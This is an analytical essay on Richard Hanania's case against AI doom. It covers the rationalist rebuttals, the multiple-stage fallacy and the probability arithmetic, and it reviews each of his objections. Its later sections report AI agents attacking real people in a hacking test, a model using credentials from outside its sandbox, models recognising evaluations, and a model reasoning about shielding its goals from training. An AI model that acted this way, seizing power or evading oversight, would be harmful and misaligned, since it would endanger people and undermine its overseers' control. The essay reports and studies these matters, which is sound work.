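# Richard Hanania's essay "AI Doomerism as Science Fiction" and the rationalist replies

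## The essay and the forecast it disputes

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, an essay in his Substack newsletter, the American political writer Richard Hanania argues that "AI doomers" are probably wrong. The label is common in this debate for people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a good chance of killing everyone. Hanania estimates a 12% chance that AI ends humanity, and a 4% chance of an extinction that people could have prevented. He disputes higher estimates and the confidence behind them, because he thinks the doomers' forecast depends on a long story that could be wrong at many points.

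Hanania is a political scientist by training, with a law degree from the University of Chicago and a doctorate from UCLA. He founded and runs a think tank, the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology. He wrote *The Origins of Woke* (2023), on civil rights law, and *Kakistocracy* (2026), on why populist movements bring corrupt and incompetent people to power. Between 2008 and the early 2010s he also wrote under a pseudonym for white supremacist and other far-right publications, work he has since disowned. AI is not his field, so he works from other people's arguments, and part of his case is that clever people disagree about nearly all of them.

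Hanania's page has no date. People often date the essay to 2023, but one remark in it is weak evidence for 2024. He mentions that the Pentagon had "recently" debunked reports of UFOs, and in March 2024 the Pentagon released a historical review that found no evidence of alien technology behind such sightings.

### The case for extinction

Most of the argument Hanania disputes comes from two overlapping communities. One is the rationalists, who gather around the website LessWrong and related blogs, and whose central figure on this subject is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Lee Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky skipped high school and college and originally set out to bring about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

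Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and only part of it gives priority to AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to the movement, has backed work on AI risk since 2015, but most of the cause areas in its 2023 report concerned global health and poverty, according to the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review in *AI #58* (2024). People concerned about AI risk agree less than a critic suggests in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, which describes a single growing coalition that opposes the technology for fear of extinction. In the same 2023 report, Open Philanthropy said that its staff and grantees "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely such risks are.

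The argument itself has many versions. A bare one has four steps.

1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals will differ from those its makers, or humanity, would want. The usual word for this is misalignment.
3. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the AI will have a reason to take them.
4. If that leads to a conflict with humans, the humans will lose.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should expect disaster, but firmly rejecting any one of them is enough to reject this argument for it. Hanania builds his essay on that asymmetry.

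People who expect superintelligence point partly to the trend in AI and partly to the lack of any known reason why intelligence should stop at the human level. In their view, humans are the first animals clever enough to ask whether there is a limit, which is no evidence that they are near one.

The claim that AI will be misaligned needs more support, because many people assume that a very intelligent machine would also be wise or kind. The orthogonality thesis is the contrary claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The stock example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could be excellent at physics, planning or persuasion, and getting better at them would give it no reason to lose interest in paperclips. Because the thesis is only about which minds are possible, it removes one reason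 to expect good goals without giving a reason to expect bad ones. Doomers therefore also need an argument about how people make AI. They usually argue that developers adjust a network automatically until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing its goals line by line, and that a system could score well while wanting any number of things.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power and resources useful. AIs whose goals were to make paperclips, cure a disease or prove theorems could all use more computers and energy, and none would get far if somebody switched it off. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people might still use up what they need to live. But power can be useful to an agent without being worth seizing. A system with modest goals, or one that might well lose, could do better by cooperating. How strongly instrumental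 convergence supports the argument therefore depends on how far-reaching the AI's goals are and how easily it could win.

Doomers often use chess to argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat a human opponent, even though no human can predict its moves. Doomers therefore do not think they need to explain in detail how a conflict with a superintelligence would go. The comparison works if skill also decides conflicts in the real world and the less skilled side cannot make up the difference with numbers, weapons or control of the power supply, but sceptics doubt that the real world is like this.

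### From LessWrong to Congress

In a paper for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky described how an AI catastrophe might unfold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wider public in 2014. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* collects warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who thought it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

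In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. He takes the risks seriously, but complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in those years, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and says a backlash was inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, he writes, politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its dangers. The mood has since changed again. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and that week Mowshowitz, in *AI #185* (2026), described a "preference cascade" in which people were finally admitting that they thought AI might well kill everyone.

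In these circles, p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because some cover the next few decades while others have no time limit, and not everyone counts the same outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to ForkLog's *The big, bad AI that isn't*, an article otherwise dismissive of such warnings. A reader commenting on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a LessWrong post, cited a 2024 survey of thousands of AI experts with a median answer of 5%, and expert forecasters who put the risk below 1%.

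Other people calculate their estimate from separate premises. *The basic case for doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives four premises odds of 50% (for the next decade), 60%, 30% and 70%, and gets about 6%. It says the numbers show only a rough order of magnitude. Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher than all of these. He and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title more or less literally.

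### The essay in outline

Hanania begins by admitting that he has always found the doomers' arguments "somewhat compelling" but felt that they were wrong. He allows that this could be motivated reasoning, because if the doomers were right he would have to stop writing about what interests him and turn to a "narrow technical issue". By his own account, then, the argument that follows is a justification for a belief he already had. That does not make it a bad argument, but it is a reason to check closely any step where he was free to choose the numbers.

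Hanania argues that the two sides have unequal burdens. A sceptic needs only one sound objection, whichever it turns out to be, so many individually weak objections can together make a strong case. In the subtitle, he asks readers to judge the anti-doomers by "the totality of their arguments" and not by their average quality.

He then lists eight views that do not sound crazy to him, ranging from diminishing returns on intelligence to a permanent stall in AI research. He gives each a probability between 10% and 35%, though he says he "just made up" the numbers. He admits that some of the views overlap and that someone else could divide the list differently. But he thinks that arguments are easier to split than to merge, and that a fuller list would therefore make doom look even less likely.

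Together, the eight objections leave the 12% chance that humanity ends. Hanania says this still seems "pretty high" and expects objections he has not thought of to lower it. He then makes two further deductions. He gives a 40% chance that AI will end humanity and nothing can be done about it, and another 40% that a solution exists in theory but politics will keep anyone from reaching it. These deductions lower his figure to 4%.

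Hanania's p(doom) is 12%, which is the figure comparable to Hinton's or the survey's. His 4% is the chance that AI would kill everyone without intervention and that people can stop it, so it is the figure to use in deciding how much effort the problem deserves. Quoting 4% as his estimate of the danger understates it by a factor of three, because it leaves out the cases in which nobody could prevent extinction.

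Read this way, the essay is less sceptical than its title suggests. Hanania's 12% is more than double the survey median, about twice the figure in *The basic case for doom*, and inside Hinton's range. Some of the gap may come from the time allowed, since Hanania sets no deadline, and he expects his number to fall. Even so, he says that a 4% chance of a preventable extinction is high enough that people should work on the problem, and that he is glad some do. He objects to those who think extinction is more likely than not, or that it follows obviously from a few maxims such as "intelligence helps you accomplish things", a group that includes Yudkowsky but not Hinton.

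In the rest of the essay, Hanania compares belief in AI doom with belief that aliens have visited Earth, another story in which many things must all be true. He warns that alarm could lead politicians and business leaders to delay a technology he expects to be a great benefit. He closes by arguing that the burden of proof is on whoever tells the elaborate story. He compares such stories to science fiction, most of which he says we can dismiss as a forecast without being able to show where each book goes wrong.

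Other critics have also likened AI doomerism to science fiction, but they mean different things by it. Konstantinou's subtitle is "AI doomerism as fan fiction". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book either opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. This complaint is about missing evidence, so new evidence could answer it. Amodei objects mostly to the tone and to calls for extreme action. Hanania objects to the structure of the forecast, and his objection would apply to any forecast that needed enough separate things to be true, however soberly it was written.

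### Who replied, and where

The largest set of replies to the essay itself is in its comment section. Many readers there attacked the mathematics. Some said the objections were not independent, and some said that the same method, applied to a list of ways AI could kill us, would make doom look nearly certain. At least one reader defended Hanania's reasoning at length. Another said the whole argument commits the "multiple-stage fallacy" and then answered all eight objections in turn, in the most complete rationalist rebuttal in the thread.

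Other readers more or less accepted the figures but thought Hanania had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. One would not board a plane with a 4% chance of crashing, and thought the number easily justified billions for safety research and a system of regulation, even if that slowed AI down. Another asked whether Hanania disagreed with the doomers' core point at all. A third reader thought the case for doom was much simpler than the one Hanania attacks: if we create something smarter than ourselves that reproduces faster, we lose control of what happens to us, even if it keeps us as pets. For that reader, several of Hanania's eight objections are beside the point, because humans could survive and still have no say in their future.

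The website prog.world carries a translated version of the essay, *Horror stories about artificial intelligence as science fiction*, which renders "doomers" as "horror story lovers".

Better-known rationalists enter the exchange mostly through what they wrote about other people's arguments. About a decade ago, Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a very low probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages without properly conditioning each on the earlier ones. One of Hanania's commenters traced the term to a forecast of Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 Republican primaries. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had discussed whether the safety of past inventions is evidence that AI will be safe, and a reader quoted him at length against Hanania. A LessWrong post argues against Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who, like Hanania, multiplies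 probabilities to reach a low figure.

Some of these borrowed replies fit less well than others. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, says that each stage of the estimate already assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. Hanania does not say this about his eight numbers, so it is harder for him to answer the charge that he ignores how the stages depend on one another.

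## Adding up many weak objections

Hanania first imagines ten objections to AI doom, each with a 20% chance of being right, and assumes that any one of them would be enough to prove the doomers wrong. Each objection then has an 80% chance of being wrong. If the objections are independent, meaning that learning whether one is right wouldn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Subtracting that from one gives an 89% chance that at least one is right, and so an 89% chance that the doomers are wrong.

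A reader who defended Hanania pointed out in the comments that the remaining 11% is an upper limit on the probability of doom. Even if every objection fails, humanity might survive for a reason nobody listed.

Hanania gives his own eight objections chances of 25%, 30%, 25%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 35% and 35%. The chance that all of them are wrong is

0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.121

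which is his 12% chance of extinction. Two more independent objections at 20% each would bring it below 8%, so he has some reason to expect a longer list to lower the figure.

Hanania makes two further deductions, 40% for the chance that no solution exists and 40% for the chance that politics blocks one that does, which leaves 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.04. The 12% chance of extinction splits into about 5 points that nobody could prevent, 3 that politics keeps people from preventing, and 4 that people can prevent.

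Both deductions are questionable. They apply only to cases where all eight objections have failed, including the one that alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) is easy. A solution is less likely to exist in those cases than in general, and Hanania does not say whether his 40% allows for this. The political figure depends partly on what people decide to do. If politics were no obstacle, the preventable share would be 7%.

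### Three assumptions behind the 12%

The commenters' complaint about independence matters more when the objections are closely connected. Suppose all ten objections in Hanania's first example depend on one underlying fact, such as how much power an AI can get from being clever. In half of possible worlds, each objection independently has a 40% chance of being right, and in the other half none is right. Each objection still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is right falls from 89% to about 50%, because it is 99% in the first half and zero in the second.

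In a less extreme case, each of Hanania's own eight figures would be 1.5 times as high in half of possible worlds and half as high in the rest. Each figure's average would stay the same, but the probability of doom would rise from 12% to 20%.

Hanania's eight figures are consistent with any chance of doom from zero to 65% if nothing is assumed about how the objections are related. The chance would be zero if at least one objection were always right. It would be 65% if the two strongest objections, at 35% each, were always right or wrong together, and the weaker ones were right only when those two were. His 12% therefore depends heavily on assuming that the objections are independent. But however they are related, anyone who accepts his figures and agrees that any one objection would be enough to prevent doom cannot think doom nearly certain. To hold that view, Yudkowsky has to reject the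 figures themselves.

The objections must also be distinct. One is that AI will seek power only if people program it to, and Hanania admits this may just be part of another objection, that alignment is easy. He also says that two others, that intelligence has diminishing returns and that we misunderstand what intelligence is, are "conceptually pretty close". Counting only the more likely objection in each pair raises the probability of doom to 22%.

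Hanania's reply that arguments are easier to split than to merge does not help him much, because splitting a claim does not make it more likely. If alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, and there are three independent ways for it to be easy, each might have about an 11% chance. Someone who gave each a modest-sounding 20% would put the overall chance at 49% without having learned anything about alignment. A longer list is useful only if it adds possibilities that were not counted in the original 30%.

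Finally, the argument requires each objection to rule out doom if it is true, and several may not. Hanania himself says that AIs checking one another "can create dangers for humanity" as well as opportunities. Diminishing returns might stop any AI from becoming much cleverer than people, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of human-level AIs could still be a threat if they controlled weapons systems and large parts of the economy. If each objection, when true, had only an even chance of preventing doom, all eight figures would halve and the probability of doom would rise to 38%.

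The table applies these changes to Hanania's eight figures and keeps his two 40% deductions.

| Change to the calculation | Extinction | Preventable extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 4% |
| Objections moderately correlated | 20% | 7% |
| Two overlapping objections dropped | 22% | 8% |
| Each objection has an even chance of sufficing | 38% | 14% |
| Overlaps dropped, and an even chance of sufficing | 50% | 18% |

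### The same sum in reverse

The same formula can illustrate the commenters' reversed version. If there are ten separate ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 20% chance, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them happens. One reader, who thought the problem was more like a hydra than a rickety tower of assumptions, listed several ways it could go wrong. Training might fail to give AIs the goals people choose, people might choose bad goals or use AI against one another, and even obedient AIs might lose out to more ruthless competitors.

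The reader who defended Hanania replied that the two lists differ because many objections can be right at once, while the chances of humanity dying in each particular way cannot add up to more than 100%, since it can die only once. A longer list of ways to die may only divide the same danger into smaller parts. A brick can kill someone in endless ways, yet death by brick is still unlikely. Someone answered that a 50% chance of extinction every year, for as long as anyone is left, does approach certainty. The defender agreed, but said that this assumes the danger it is supposed to prove.

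The defender is right about the brick, but the reply does not fully answer the objection. Humanity could face several dangers at once, each enough to kill everyone, just as several objections could be right at once, each enough to rule out doom. A better reply is that the two lists belong at different steps of the same calculation. If any one of Hanania's eight objections would rule out doom, extinction is possible only if all eight fail, which has a 12% chance. In that case, ten routes to extinction at 20% each would make it 89% likely, so the overall chance would be about 11%. The commenters get 89% by treating the routes as independent, but a permanent halt in AI research, for example, would close them all.

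This reply works only if each objection, if true, would be enough to prevent catastrophe, and the reader with the hydra was in effect denying that. Even if alignment is easy, somebody could order an obedient AI to do something terrible. An objection that rules out only one of ten routes to catastrophe should count for much less than the figure Hanania gives it.

TFD's *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how anyone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. TFD adds that people rarely calculate the total, and tend just to call the case "disjunctive", meaning that it has many alternative routes. Hanania's case against doom is disjunctive, and he does calculate the total. If the probabilities he gives the individual objections are too high, his 88% chance that the sceptics are right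 is also too high, and his 12% chance of doom is correspondingly too low.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard example of this error is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, lists the six stages: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%.

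By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, treated this as a clear example of a general mistake.

One surprising result cannot show that 2% was wrong, and the Alignment Forum entry allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The last two stages are better evidence of a mistake. Silver seems to have judged them as they looked in August 2015, but he should have assumed that Trump had already won the early contests. He later raised his estimate, but not by enough. Fortune (2016) reports that in early January he gave Trump 12 or 13%, about twice what four remaining coin tosses would imply. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) calls the nomination "near-inevitable" by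 early February and says that Silver's site had "committed to a wrong path" with the six stages.

Yudkowsky describes three errors that usually go together. People don't assume, when judging each stage, that the earlier stages have happened. Even those who try adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. They also forget that the outcome may be reached in other ways. Finally, they prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make any outcome look unlikely, which will tempt someone who wants a low estimate to list more.

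Multiplying stages is not a mistake in itself. For any three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and this holds whether or not the events are independent. A jar of jelly beans, an example from a LessWrong comment, shows what the word "given" does. The beans are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The chance of drawing a hundred blue ones is one in three, since the first blue bean settles the colour of the rest. Anyone who multiplied a third by itself a hundred times would get almost zero.

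*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives a less extreme case. If a claim that is really 90% likely is divided into 24 steps, someone who gives each step 95% will put the whole at only 29%. They would need to give each step 99.6% to get back to 90%. Doomers can make this mistake too. The post is a dialogue about AI, and its optimist uses the example against its pessimist, who has argued that two dozen things will change once AIs are stronger than humans and that people cannot get them all right the first time.

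All three of Yudkowsky's charges apply to Hanania's estimate, to different degrees. Hanania never asks how likely his last objection would be if the first seven had failed. Because he thinks two pairs of objections are closely related, the failure of one in a pair should lower his confidence in the other. He leaves out extinction through human misuse of AI, which several of his objections would not prevent. He also gives no objection less than 10%, not even the idea that some law connects reason with morality. If he gave 1% to each of the three he thinks weakest, his probability of doom would rise from 12% to 16%. These problems are a good reason to think 12% is too low on his own assumptions, but they do not show that the true figure is anywhere near Yudkowsky's.

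Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in this way. He had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman disagreed, replying that each of his probabilities already assumed that nothing had gone wrong earlier. His *Multiple Stage Fallacy* adds that building such a model makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up, whereas Hanania set no such threshold.

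Even in good faith, it is hard to make thirty separate estimates that account for how success at one step changes the odds of later ones. A reply to Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well despite those odds, one explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would improve the odds at nearly every later step.

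### Later estimates

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Bentham's Bulldog gave a 10% chance that nobody will build superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training will make them safe, 70% that better alignment methods will work if that training fails, 60% that near-misses will lead people to shut AI down, and 20% that AI will be unable to defeat humanity. Each figure assumes that the earlier possibilities did not come true, so he can multiply the chances of each one failing. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

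Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the LessWrong post against this estimate. He argues that Bentham's Bulldog states the condition without applying it. One reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for trusting better alignment methods is that developers can steer an AI through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for behaviour they want. But by that stage, ordinary training of this kind has already failed. Harms also suggests merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which is equivalent to two stages at 70% each but sounds much bolder.

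Harms warns against giving each stage a number that seems reasonable from the outside. For example, a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any one year implies a 63% chance of doom over a century. But better conditioning alone would not bring Bentham's Bulldog close to Yudkowsky. If the failure of ordinary training lowered the chance that better methods would work from 70% to 40%, the total probability of doom would only double, to about 5%. Most of Harms's reply is therefore about whether the individual stages are plausible.

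Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates* and puts the probability of doom at roughly 50%, starts, like Hanania, from the point that a single correct objection defeats the case for doom, but uses it to challenge sceptics. Shapira's "Doom Train" lists eleven such objections, including that human-level AI is not coming soon and that intelligence brings moral goodness. Anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one. Shapira wants sceptics to say which, whereas Hanania thinks they can give a little credence to each without choosing.

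In June 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had debated Shapira assigned probabilities to the eleven claims on the list and got 30.63%. The writer then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried, which reduced it to 2.76%. A commenter pointed out that the three multipliers together come to 0.09, so the result could not have exceeded 9%, whatever probabilities the writer gave the claims.

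About a year later the same writer published an estimate of 17.42%. (The later post gives the earlier result as 3.38%, from a starting figure of 37.5%, but the multipliers are the same.) New evidence had raised the starting figure to 42.22%, which the old multipliers would have reduced to only 3.8%. Most of the increase came from a change of method. The writer dropped the adjustments for failed prophecies and unworried insiders, and instead averaged the new starting figure with the superforecasters' 0.88%, which got 60% of the weight.

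*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, contains the closest academic counterpart to Hanania's calculation. It compares humanity's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. The four defences are that science never produces extremely powerful AI, that humanity bans it, that its goals keep it from destroying us, and that people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The paper judges each defence on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of doom is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%.

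Like Hanania, the three philosophers hold that a single success is enough to save humanity, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson. They think sceptics should have to explain how humanity survives. They also think each explanation faces serious difficulties, so they put the chance of doom at 5% or higher. They count more outcomes as doom than Hanania does, including near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy, and they look a few thousand years ahead.

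Hanania's eight objections fit into these layers, and grouping them shows where his optimism comes from. Four of them (easy alignment, no built-in drive for power, benevolence and a willingness to bargain) concern the AI's goals and together give a 57% chance of safety. Rivalry between AIs gives a separate 10% chance. The other three (diminishing returns, a permanent stall in research and a mistaken idea of intelligence) together give a 68% chance that AI will never be powerful enough to destroy us. Without those three, his estimate of extinction would be 38%.

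## The eight objections, one by one

Hanania gives each of his eight objections only a sentence or two. Fuller versions of most of them come from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts. The main reply is the comment that answered all eight in order.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence (25%)

A superintelligence might be far cleverer than people but gain little from it. That depends on how much room there is to improve on human performance, which Grace calls "headroom" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). There is none in noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. Weather is chaotic, so an AI probably couldn't forecast it much further ahead than people do. In court, a superhuman prosecutor would soon face a superhuman defence lawyer, which would limit the prosecutor's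 advantage. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

Another of her arguments helps Hanania more. She says humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate what they learn, and that one person's intelligence adds very little. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. So an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person would still be far weaker than a society.

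The commenter replies that an AI could work much faster than people. The best human experts may find a couple of serious software flaws a year. The commenter thinks an AI that was no cleverer but found a couple an hour could take over nearly every device on the internet. Grace's argument has the same weakness, because many fast copies of one AI would be more like a society than like von Neumann, and she herself expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating.

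Physical limits may matter more. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who argues that an AI that designed a faster chip for itself would still need a factory, a lot of energy and materials from all over the world. Limits like these would slow a takeover and give people time to respond, so they make extinction less likely without ruling it out.

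### Alignment proves easy (30%)

Hanania imagines telling a language model to use common sense, so that it won't turn anyone into a ham sandwich when they say "make me a ham sandwich". In a 2023 interview, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he had suggested to Hanson a similar instruction, that the AI not make us regret creating it. They quickly thought of ways a literal-minded AI could obey, such as killing everyone or altering their brains so that they felt no regret.

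Pinker finds that kind of literal-mindedness absurd. He argues that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand a sentence, because working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. Language models largely support his point. But the commenter says the difficulty is getting an AI to care what people mean, not getting it to understand them. An AI could know exactly what people mean by a sandwich and not care, and nobody knows how to train an advanced AI to care.

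Grace makes a better case for optimism. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. In his example, an AI whose values left out boredom might aim for a future of one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose doesn't look human either, yet programs that learn faces from photographs don't leave out the nose. An AI might learn human values just as accurately, and a close match may be good enough, since people's own values differ. She makes an exception for an AI that pretends to have the right goals until it is free to pursue its own.

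The recent evidence is mixed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four leading models for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The tests found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research, though models often refused to help.

A few months later, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in one of the institute's routine tests of hacking ability took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. In October AISI published an analysis of the model involved, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful,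 so it attacked despite having the common sense Hanania asks for.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But newer models are also more likely to remark that they are being tested. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported the same month on a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 tests of ability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. When a model has recognised a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and can't rule out Grace's exception.

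Easy alignment would prevent an accidental takeover if every developer bothered to use the easy method, but it would not prevent deliberate misuse.

### AI seeks power only if people program it to (25%)

Pinker writes that no "law of complex systems" turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". Hanania also quotes the joke that follows in Pinker's book, that women are a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. Pinker argues that people want to dominate others because natural selection was a competition, and that engineers who design a mind don't have to give it the same desires.

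One commenter replied that women who buy coconut oil wish monkeys no harm, but the monkeys lose their forest anyway. An AI could destroy people in the same way without wanting to conquer them. The commenter also objects to the word "program". If developers understood their systems as well as NASA understands its rockets, they might get only the behaviour they put in. Nobody understands today's systems that well, so the commenter expects the tendency to seek power that instrumental convergence predicts.

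Grace doubts that this prediction holds for every AI. It fits an agent that always takes whatever action best serves its goal, such as a thermostat that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Real systems may pursue goals only in familiar ways. A machine made of a huge number of if-then rules could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it. Buyers may prefer such machines, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. An AI with short-term goals would also have little reason to gather power, just as a chess player who only wants to win the current timed game has little reason to stop and save up for better training.

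There is now some evidence against Hanania here. Nobody told Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, but a hacking test invites attacks, and breaking a task's rules is very different from wanting power in general. The other case is closer to the theory. Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Protecting one's goals from change is one behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, and it appeared here without anyone programming it.

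Even if Hanania is right, someone could deliberately program an AI to seek power. Pinker's advice about a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" is "Don't build one", which works only if everyone follows it.

### Reason brings morality (10%)

Hanania suggests there may be a law connecting reason with morality, since humans are more moral than other animals and, he thinks, the smartest people and societies are the most ethical. One commenter offered Stalin, who was well read, as a counterexample. To illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the same commenter suggested spending a few minutes planning how to get as many paperclips as possible, which anyone can do without coming to value paperclips.

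Pinker's view supports the commenter here. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings ambition, and Hanania can't use Pinker's view of the mind to support both objections. Mythos 5 is also a small piece of evidence against a law that intelligence brings kindness, since it could describe the harm and still do it.

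A law like this would nearly rule out extinction by a superintelligence, if the morality in question gave weight to human survival. It would not cover AIs that became powerful enough to do great damage before they became wise enough to refrain.

### AI will trade with us (10%)

People who doubt that a superintelligence would bargain with humans argue that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that we would if we could. Ants could clean pipes, chase off other insects and find leaks inside walls. She estimates that a million of them eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5. We don't trade with them because we can't explain the job to them, but AIs will be able to talk to us. One of her readers pointed out that very little communication may be enough, since monkeys in Bali steal tourists' belongings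 and swap them back for snacks.

Hanania cites Grace for the idea that AI will keep us around, but she argues only that the comparison with ants is bad. She concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. We would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. The commenter adds that an AI that can persuade people doesn't need to pay them, and that people can't look inside it to check whether it intends to keep a bargain.

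Trade would protect humans only while their work was worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. This protection could matter a lot early on, when AIs still depend on people to run power stations and make chips. Trade is therefore a reason to expect delay, and Grace herself expects only "niche uses" for a while.

### AIs check one another (10%)

Most of the case for this objection comes from Hanson's work. In the interview, he tells Hanania that any ordinary corporation is already "a superintelligence of sorts". Walmart knows more than any person and can improve itself, but competitors limit what it can do. Hanson applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which someone tells an AI to make an exact copy of a strawberry. A single all-powerful AI might wreck the world in the process, but one AI among a million equals would have to avoid angering the rest. Disaster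 would require one system to outgrow all the others before anyone could react, and Hanson puts the chance that a fast takeoff of this kind ends the world below 1%.

His critics think people could easily fail to notice. Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two of the worst flaws in the software that runs the internet, went undiscovered for about two and seven years, respectively. The commenter expects the first sufficiently advanced AI to stop anyone from building a rival. If several arrived together, they could verify one another's intentions and make deals, but humans could not take part.

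The main weakness of this objection is that a balance of power among AIs protects humans only if some of the powerful AIs are on the humans' side, so the problem of alignment remains. Rivalry makes a sudden takeover by one AI less likely, but it does less to prevent a gradual loss of control to many.

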